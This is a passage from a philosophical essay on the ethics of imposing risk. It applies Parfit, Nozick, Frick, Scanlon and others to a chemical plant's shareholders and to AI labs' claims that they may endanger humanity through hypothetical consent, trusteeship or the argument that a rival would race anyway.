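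Parfit thought that people excuse such acts through mistakes in moral arithmetic. According to the reading notes on adambrown.info, these mistakes include ignoring very small chances that affect many people or recur many times, and assuming that imperceptible effects cannot make an act wrong. Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, considers the question for industrial disasters. The Bhopal gas leak and the Chernobyl explosion killed or sickened some people and caused many others harm that was allegedly too slight to notice.

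Parfit also rejected what he called the share-of-the-total view, on which each person in a joint effort accounts for an equal share of the result. He imagined a hundred miners in a flooding shaft, whom four people can save by standing on a platform that raises the lift. I could be one of the four. If I instead go elsewhere and save ten other people by myself, a fifth person will take my place on the platform. All 110 people live if I leave, yet on the share-of-the-total view I should stay, because I would save 25 people by staying and only ten by leaving. The manager makes the same mistake when he assigns each shareholder a millionth of the danger without asking what any of them did or whether it made a difference.

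In a draft, *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) withdrew part of his argument, the claim that we must sometimes judge an act by the effects of what people do together. This does not help the manager. Each torturer's act is bad enough on its own, because a little pain for each of a thousand people adds up to a lot of pain.

The shareholder's share of the danger, if it is hers at all, similarly falls on 500 people. If we value a life at $10 million, her share costs the neighbours $50 and saves her $2. A 400-mile trip to see a friend may well be worth more than $50 to her, which is one reason it is permissible for her to drive there but not to endanger the neighbours for $2.

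### Whether a buyer of existing shares adds any risk

Most shareholders buy their shares from other investors. If Ann buys ten shares in the plant from Bill, the company gets none of her money and the valve is as likely to fail after the sale as before, so Ann seems to have imposed no risk on anyone.

If that is right, the manager has nothing to combine. A million contributions of zero add up to zero, so the whole 1 in 100 risk must come from the people who decided to leave the valve alone. Ann needed no permission to buy her shares because buying them endangered nobody, so her freedom to buy them does not permit the manager to endanger others.

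Ann may contribute a little. Her purchase may nudge up the share price, which makes it easier for the company to raise money by issuing new shares or to pay its staff in shares. Economists disagree about how much one purchase moves a price, and other investors often sell when the price rises. Ann can also vote, and although her vote will usually change nothing, in a close election it could put in directors who leave the valve alone. She would then account for far more than a millionth of the danger. Her contribution therefore depends on what she does and when, and has no fixed connection with the manager's figure of 1 in 100 million.

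People who buy newly issued shares fund the company, and the first backers of a start-up may make a dangerous project possible. But they give the manager money, which could just as easily pay for safety improvements such as a new valve. Their investment does not include the neighbours' consent to the risk.

Ann might still have a reason not to hold the shares. If someone buys a cheap watch that she suspects was stolen, she benefits from a theft she did not cause, and we may think less of her for it. The same complaint might apply to Ann, but it would not make her one of the people who endangered the neighbours.

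### Why people may impose everyday risks

Giving everyone a veto over every risk would bring ordinary life to a halt, which philosophers call the problem of paralysis. Permitting any risk whose total benefits exceed its total harms could leave some people bearing all the danger for other people's benefit. *Risk and Rights* (Steigleder 2012) looks for principles that respect the rights of both those who impose risks and those who bear them. Most such attempts appeal to some mixture of reciprocity, shared benefit, precaution and compensation.

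Charles Fried suggested that people would agree to let one another impose "normal" risks of death, because each would gain the freedom to pursue his own ends. Nozick thought it would be fairer to pay people for every risk they undergo, but that working out and making all the payments would cost far too much. He also objected that under Fried's trade, children may die from other people's risks before they have had a chance to impose any. The plant's neighbours get an even worse deal than the children, because they will never be able to expose the shareholders to a 1 in 100 chance of death.

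Shared benefit was central to Hansson's account of driving. But even if the benefits justify the danger, as *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving* (2016) assumes, the risks may still justify public measures to reduce them. A driver must also take some care, since she may not set out drunk or with worn brakes. If she could remove all the danger of a 400-mile trip by paying $2, we would expect her to pay it. The plant's shareholders can do the same by giving up $2 each for the repair.

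Compensation makes some risks easier to justify. Endörfer argues that a ban on highly beneficial but risky activities is often indefensible, and that a duty to compensate the victims is likely to be an important part of any compromise. Nozick suggested a way to compensate people for risks of death while they are still alive. If the law required a payment to the estate of anyone who died, a person could sell the right to that payment and spend the money. The plant's manager has offered the neighbours no such compensation.

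Nozick also asked whether people who ban a risky activity must compensate those they stop. He thought that people who forbid an epileptic to drive must make up for the disadvantage, because almost everyone drives and life without a car can be hard. But when he asked whether people living near a manufacturer must pay him to give up a very risky but efficient process, he answered, "Surely not." The manufacturer loses only his most profitable option, and the same would be true of the plant's shareholders.

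The philosopher Johann Frick argues that we may sometimes impose many small risks even when they add up to a large harm. His test is whether we can justify the risk to each person given her prospects beforehand. In one of his examples, a virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of two vaccines. One vaccine saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The other gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of escaping unharmed and a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. Frick thinks we may choose the riskier vaccine, although about a thousand children will die, because it is the better bet for each child.

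Frick compares the danger each person bears with what that person gains, whereas the manager divides the risk among the people who impose it. However many shareholders the manager adds, each neighbour still has a 1 in 100 chance of death and gains nothing in return. The delivery firm is different because its 200 million miles are spread across thousands of towns, so no resident faces much danger from its vans. If all the vans drove down one street, its residents would have a serious complaint.

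The manager's way of dividing the risk also makes it sound smaller than it is. The legal philosopher John Oberdiek holds that when we can describe a risk in several ways, we should use the gravest description. The plant's neighbours would then face a 1 in 100 chance of death from the valve, even if someone could redescribe it as a million much smaller chances. A reviewer of Oberdiek's book *Imposing Risk* on the legal scholarship website Jotwell objects that this approach may condemn too much when risks are reciprocal and many people share the benefits, but allows that it may have more force for a pedestrian who never drives. The neighbours are in much the same position as that pedestrian.

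Other writers doubt that the size of a risk is what makes it permissible. Burri (2022), in *Conceptualising morally permissible risk imposition without quantified individual risks*, argues that we should rely less on figures for the risk that each agent imposes. Nozick made the related observation that trains may endanger a passer-by as much as a forced game of Russian roulette with enough chambers in the gun, yet people might permit the trains and prohibit the game because the trains are valuable enough. If so, the manager's argument fails before he adds up any permissions, since a shareholder whose share of the risk is no bigger than a motorist's does not thereby have the same permission.

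### Separate risks and shared risks

Two dangers can have the same expected death toll and still be very different. A single failure at the plant might kill all 500 neighbours, or the plant might give off a chemical that has an independent chance of poisoning each of them. A danger to the whole world's population can also take either form.

| Danger | Expected deaths | Chance that nobody dies | Chance that everyone dies |
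|---|---|---|---|
| 500 separate risks of 1 in 100 | 5 | 0.7% | Practically zero |
| One shared 1 in 100 risk to 500 people | 5 | 99% | 1% |
| 8 billion separate risks of 1 in 1,000 | 8 million | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| One shared 1 in 1,000 risk to 8 billion people | 8 million | 99.9% | 0.1% |

If 8 billion people each face a separate 1 in 1,000 risk of death, the number who die will almost certainly be within 10,000 of 8 million. That is nearly seven years' worth of the world's road deaths, so a permission to drive does not cover it. But someone might have a permission to impose these risks if they came with benefits large enough to make them a good bet for everybody, as the riskier vaccine was for the children. An executive might then say that this permission also covers a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone.

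He argues that each person's chance of death is the same in both cases, so anyone who considers only individual prospects, as Frick does, has no obvious reason to treat the cases differently. The shared risk may even look better, because it will most likely kill nobody, whereas the separate risks are practically certain to kill millions.

However, the shared risk could destroy things that the separate risks would leave intact. A mother who dies from a separate risk can expect her children to outlive her, and her town will still have a school and a hospital. If everyone dies together, there will be no children, and nobody will carry on anything she cared about. Philosophers disagree about whether people who are never born can have a complaint. But people alive today have an interest in what happens after they die, and a person's own chance of dying does not measure that interest.

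A permission to impose separate risks normally comes with conditions. Health officials who choose the riskier vaccine have to count the deaths, and must withdraw it if it turns out to kill one child in 50. Nobody could meet such conditions after a disaster that killed everyone. A good record beforehand would not be very reassuring either, since an event with a 1 in 1,000 chance each time will most likely not happen the first hundred times people risk it.

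Dividing the risk among investors helps the executive's case even less when the risk threatens everyone. Suppose an AI company with a billion shares releases a model that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone. Each share accounts for a one-in-a-trillion risk to each person, which seems far more innocent than the figure for the chemical plant. But the model endangers 8 billion people, so each share accounts for 0.008 expected deaths, and a small investor with 125 shares accounts for one expected death. She would have to drive about 80 million miles to impose as much risk.

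Of the usual reasons for permitting everyday risks, shared benefit is the most likely to apply to a catastrophic risk. But dividing the company into more shares would not increase the model's benefit to the people it endangered.

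## Whether a lab can act for humanity and presume its consent

An AI executive can stop relying on investors' permission and say that he works for everybody. The plant's manager served one owner at the expense of 500 outsiders, but a lab that serves humanity has no outsiders, because it serves everyone it endangers. The nemo dat principle then doesn't rule out the risk, since people can accept risks to themselves, as a patient does when she agrees to surgery. This is probably the labs' best reply, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both put something like it in writing.

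### What the two companies have promised

OpenAI wrote in its 2018 Charter, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity," which evidently meant that investors would come second. The company also said it expected to need a lot of money, and promised to minimise conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders that could compromise broad benefit.

It is unclear whether OpenAI still stands by that sentence. In April, Altman (2026) set out five new principles in *Our principles*: democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. He kept the mission of making sure artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, but left out the fiduciary duty. He did not explain this change, although he promised to be open about when, how and why the company's principles change. In June, OpenAI (2026) said the five principles guided its work, though the Charter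 was still on its website later that month. An executive who cited the duty today would be relying on a sentence that OpenAI has neither clearly withdrawn nor repeated.

Anthropic's certificate of incorporation states the company's purpose. Willison (2026), who compared versions of the certificate, reports that the 2021 text committed the company to developing AI "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions say "for the long term benefit of humanity". In its 2026 prospectus, Anthropic calls this its "Company Purpose", a term that a Los Angeles Times columnist counted 42 times, and warns investors that it may not achieve it. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must weigh that purpose against profit, but the public cannot sue if the company weighs them badly.

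### Who appointed the trustee

People can have a trustee they never chose. A grandmother may leave money in trust for her grandchildren without asking them, and the trustee still owes them loyalty. So the fact that nobody elected the labs does not by itself show that they cannot act for humanity. But the grandmother owned the money, whereas the founders of an AI company did not own other people's safety before they took charge of it.

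Roman law offers a closer comparison in its rules for people who looked after an absent neighbour's affairs without being asked. If a storm takes off the neighbour's roof while she is abroad, you may have it repaired and charge her for the work. German law still has such rules, which require you to act in her interest and according to her actual or presumed wishes, tell her as soon as you can, and wait for her decision unless delay would be dangerous. An AI company could accept the role on these terms, but it would have to find out what people want, and could not keep relying on their presumed consent once they were able to decide for themselves.

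Beneficiaries of an ordinary trust can sue the trustee, and a court can replace him. In England, if all the beneficiaries are adults and agree, they can usually end the trust and take the property. Humanity has no comparable powers over either company.

OpenAI's case is the stronger of the two, because a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the business, and charities often serve the public at large. The attorneys general of California and Delaware can hold the Foundation to its purpose. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critics' website, complains that all but two of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued over its move away from its non-profit structure, but a jury found in May 2026 that he had sued too late, and the judge agreed. According to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026), the jury did not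 decide whether his complaint was justified. An ordinary member of the public probably could not have brought such a case before a jury, since courts seldom let people sue a charity merely because it exists to benefit everyone.

KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic's filing describes its founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The independent trust that is supposed to check them may be weaker than its four of seven board seats suggest. Ortutay explains that the trust elects three directors by itself, but can appoint or remove the fourth only with the consent of a committee that the founders are expected to control. The public has no vote, whether the trust or the founders control the board.

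A trustee's power to take risks is also limited. He may invest in shares, which can fall, but he normally has to spread the money across several investments. If he puts the whole fund into one start-up, he has probably done wrong even if the start-up prospers. Different limits apply to risks to life. A guardian may agree to a dangerous operation for a child who will otherwise die, but may not enter her in a dangerous stunt for prize money, even if all the money goes to her.

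A trustee who personally gains from a risk has a conflict of interest, so he normally needs the beneficiaries' informed consent or a court's approval. Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, which reduces the conflict, but the rest would still be worth billions. They also stand to gain influence and fame, which are harder to give away.

Speaking of "humanity" as one beneficiary can also hide that a lab serving humanity still has to answer to each person it endangers. Similarly, a trustee for three siblings may not risk one sibling's life to enrich the family, even if the family would gain overall.

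### The unconscious patient and the hypothetical contract

Nobody has asked humanity for its consent, so a lab must rely on what people would say if asked. Doctors do this too. When an ambulance brings in an unconscious man with a ruptured spleen, the surgeon operates because the man may die if she waits and would almost certainly agree to surgery if he were awake.

A doctor cannot presume consent when there is evidence that the patient would refuse. In the Canadian case *Malette v. Shulman* (1990), a doctor gave blood to an unconscious woman who carried a card refusing it on religious grounds. The transfusion may well have saved her life, but the court awarded her $20,000.

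The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin doubted that hypothetical agreement can justify an arrangement by itself. In *The Original Position* (1973), an essay on Rawls, he wrote that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". Suppose I would have sold you a painting for $100 on Monday because I did not know its value. If I learn its value on Tuesday, nobody can make me sell it to you for $100 on Wednesday on the ground that I would have agreed earlier. Dworkin thought that asking what people would agree to may draw attention to reasons why an arrangement is fair, but that only those reasons justify it. On this view, saying that people would consent to something because it is good for them adds nothing to saying that it is good for them.

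David Enoch defends a limited role for hypothetical consent in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (2017). He distinguishes two senses of autonomy, sovereignty (having the final say over one's own life) and non-alienation (living by one's deepest commitments). Only actual consent respects sovereignty, but hypothetical consent can matter to non-alienation. If two unconscious patients have the same injury and prospects, but only one belongs to a faith that forbids transfusions, what each would say gives the surgeon a reason to treat them differently, so Dworkin's objection seems too sweeping.

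Enoch's argument gives weight to each person's own commitments, so it helps a lab less than it first appears to. A farmer who cares most about leaving his land to his grandchildren may refuse a gamble that a childless physicist would accept. A lab therefore cannot settle whether people would consent by asking what a sensible person would want, especially if it assumes that sensible people think like its staff.

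The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made the strongest case that people have reason to accept the gamble. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares developing AI far more capable than humans to risky surgery for a fatal condition. Everyone now alive will eventually die, and such an AI might greatly postpone our deaths, so he argues that even a high chance of catastrophe can be worth accepting for people who already exist. On many of his assumptions, a brief pause before full deployment would still be best.

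The bargain is not equally good for everyone. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of killing everybody and otherwise leads to cures that add five years to each life. A woman with two years to live can expect to gain about 4.3 years, while a girl with 70 years ahead of her can expect to lose 2.5. If the cures added 20 years instead, the girl would gain too, so whether the bargain is good for her depends on promises that nobody can yet check.

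Contractualists such as T. M. Scanlon think that an act is wrong if every set of principles permitting it could reasonably be rejected. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he compares people's objections individually rather than adding them up, so a small benefit to each of billions of people cannot outweigh a grave loss to one. The girl could object to a principle that lets companies impose this gamble on her, but the dying woman, who has more years at stake, could object to one that forbids it. However, the woman would die of her disease, whereas the company would have killed the girl, and most of us think endangering someone requires a stronger reason than leaving her without a new drug.

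The company usually has a third option, which is to spend another year on safety tests. This would reduce the woman's chance but might remove much of the danger to the girl. To justify skipping the tests, an executive would have to show that the girl could not reasonably insist on them, and he could not show this by pointing to his investors' impatience.

### When people can be asked

A surgeon can't presume a patient's consent if he can wake the patient and ask. A lab can likewise ask most people, and large companies already ask people about their products all the time. The presumption might still cover young children and future generations, who cannot answer, but they have the most years of life to lose, which weakens the case for presuming their consent.

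OpenAI's leaders seem to accept that the decision is not theirs. Altman wrote in April that key decisions about AI should be made through democratic processes and "not just" by AI labs. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, he and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes him saying that "soon society will have to decide" how much smarter than people AI may become. A company cannot presume society's consent if society has yet to decide.

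If a lab asked humanity for consent, people would disagree. The surgeon does not face this problem, because he has only one patient. A 60 per cent majority could not consent for the other 40 per cent, just as the plant's 499 willing neighbours could not consent for the last one. The realistic substitute for unanimity is a public decision under fair rules, as with a careful safety licence, and a lab needs to obtain that decision rather than presume it.

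### What people have said about AI

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, published a *Statement on Superintelligence* that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that the work would be safe and controllable, and until there was "strong public buy-in" (quoted in Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025). Tens of thousands of people signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The statement does not define "strong" or specify which public has to agree. Because the signatories are self-selected, surveys are a better guide to what everyone else thinks.

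*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites the main result of a survey the institute also commissioned, that 64 per cent of Americans think superintelligence should not be developed until it is demonstrably safe. That figure includes people who thought nobody should ever develop it. The paper also cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll as supporting evidence, but that poll, from 2023, addressed a different question and found that 61 per cent thought AI was a threat to humanity's future.

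Gallup and the Pew Research Center are large polling organisations with no campaign to promote. At the other extreme, Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience of a Harvard talk by Nate Soares, who co-wrote a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone.

| Survey | Who answered | What they were asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
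| Gallup, spring 2025 | 3,128 US adults | Keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible with fewer rules | 80% keep the rules, 9% go fast |
| Pew, spring 2025 | Adults in 25 countries | Whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned | In the median country, 34% more concerned, 16% more excited |
| Pew, June 2025 | 5,023 US adults | The same | 50% more concerned, 10% more excited |
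| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 US adults | How superhuman AI should be developed, if at all | 64% not until proven safe and controllable, or never; 5% fast and without regulation |
| Kestin and Soares, March 2026 | 89 people at the talk | Whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war | 93% agreed before the talk, 96% after |

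The Gallup question is the most useful because it made people choose between two things they might want. But it did not mention catastrophe, and a company could say that its safety rules are already good enough. The institute's question is closer to the issue, but almost anyone would accept "proven safe" as a condition if nobody told them what they would give up for it. Pew's question is about daily life, and someone who worries about losing her job may have no view on superintelligence. None of these surveys asked whether people would accept a stated chance of disaster in return for stated benefits.

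We can't infer public opinion from the Harvard audience, since people who attend a talk arguing that AI will kill everyone are likely to be worried already. A 2023 poll that put the same global-priority question to 1,001 American voters found 70 per cent in agreement. The change in the audience's opinions is more interesting. Before the talk, the median answer put the risk of human extinction or permanent disempowerment at 40 to 60 per cent if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. Afterwards it was 60 to 80 per cent. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

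Executives sometimes suggest that the public would be more willing if it understood AI better. The Harvard results offer little support for this, although a talk by an enthusiast might have moved people the other way. An informed public's answer would depend partly on who informed it, which is another reason not to let an interested party guess that answer.

Opinion also varies a lot between countries. In Pew's international survey, about half of Americans and Italians were more concerned than excited about AI, but only 16 per cent of South Koreans were. These polls suggest that many people would accept AI only if somebody makes it safe first, and a lab that warns investors its safeguards are incomplete has not yet met that condition.

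### The argument that a worse rival would lead

Executives often say that superintelligence is coming whether or not people want it, so the public is better off if a careful company builds it first. This argument does not rely on anyone's consent, just as a driver whose runaway lorry is about to hit a crowd does not need consent to steer it towards fewer people.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given the fullest version of this argument. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he argued that if one company does not build powerful AI, others will build it nearly as fast, and that if all companies in democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. Anthropic has described its work as a bet that it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier than to leave it to others. In September 2026, Amodei called for the industry to slow down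 together. But on thezvi's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the company refuses to slow down alone and claims that it will lose to its rivals unless its AI systems help build their successors.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who joined Anthropic in late 2025, is more uncomfortable with the position. In an essay on his move, he put the chance of the technology destroying humanity's future in double digits and said that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. He also thought that no lab had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He joined because he thought he could do more good inside, working on the character of Anthropic's models. He does not claim that the public has consented. His argument is about how an individual can do some good in a bad situation, and someone could accept it while thinking that the law should stop the company.

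The argument is strong if its factual claims are true. Suppose that without the careful company, a careless rival would certainly build superintelligence, with a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe. If the careful company competes, it has an even chance of building superintelligence first, with only a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. The overall risk then falls to 15 per cent for everyone. It would be hard for anyone to reasonably reject a principle that allowed this, and each person would have reason to agree to it.

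But competition may make both companies hurry. If the careful company's risk rises to 15 per cent and the rival's to 30, the overall risk becomes 22.5 per cent, and everyone would have been safer if the careful company had stayed out. Which outcome is more likely depends on how much the newcomer speeds up the race, and the history is not encouraging. OpenAI's founders wanted a counterweight to Google, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they wanted a safer company, and Musk started xAI after falling out with OpenAI. All of them could point to a rival they considered worse, and their companies have made the race much larger.

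Critics also question whether the rivals would keep racing. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence, and that an American race could provoke it to do so. But Scher and colleagues, who work at an institute that wants to halt the technology, estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. So the argument that rivals would race on has some force for a single company deciding whether to stop. Scher and colleagues conclude that companies and governments have to stop together, and describe the labs as stuck in a collective action problem, in which each does what seems sensible by itself and all end up worse off.

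Roussel and colleagues used game theory to examine when a state should pause. In their model, two states compete to build superintelligence, and each can race or pause. A state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, while one that pauses is slower but safe if it wins. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner, and a catastrophe is worth −*C* to each side. Suppose the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything and the technology is fairly predictable. If both race, each has an expected payoff of 0.425 − 0.15*C*. If one pauses while the other races, its chance of winning falls to about 18 per cent and its expected payoff is roughly 0.18 − 0.12*C*. Pausing alone is therefore better once a catastrophe is about nine times as bad as victory is good. If the rival also pauses, pausing is better once a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad.

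A state that cares mostly about power might value victory so highly that it keeps racing. Someone who claims to act for humanity could hardly value victory that highly, since he would presumably think extinction far more than nine times as bad as his side's victory is good. The model is simple, and the paper has not been peer reviewed. It covers states and assumes every racer is equally dangerous, so it cannot test a lab's claim to be safer than its rivals. But it does show that expecting rivals to race anyway is not enough to justify racing.

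Recent events suggest that companies have more room to hold back than the argument implies. According to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*, OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September for safety work, and that this hurt it competitively, while Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. These short pauses do not prove that a company could stop for years, but an executive who says he cannot spare two months for a test should have to show why.

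If a manager can show that a worse rival would otherwise lead and that his company's work lowers the danger, he has a justification, but it rests on the results rather than on his duty to shareholders. A government laboratory with no shareholders could make the same argument. He may add that he needs to please investors because staying at the frontier is expensive. Their returns are then an expense of his plan, like electricity, and he may not endanger people to earn investors more than the plan requires.

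The argument can also require a company to abandon its investors' interests. If a safer competitor were about to succeed, the same reasoning would favour stepping aside, even if the company's share price fell. In its Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, typically once that project has a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years. Altman's April principles mention only periods of collaboration with governments and other developers.
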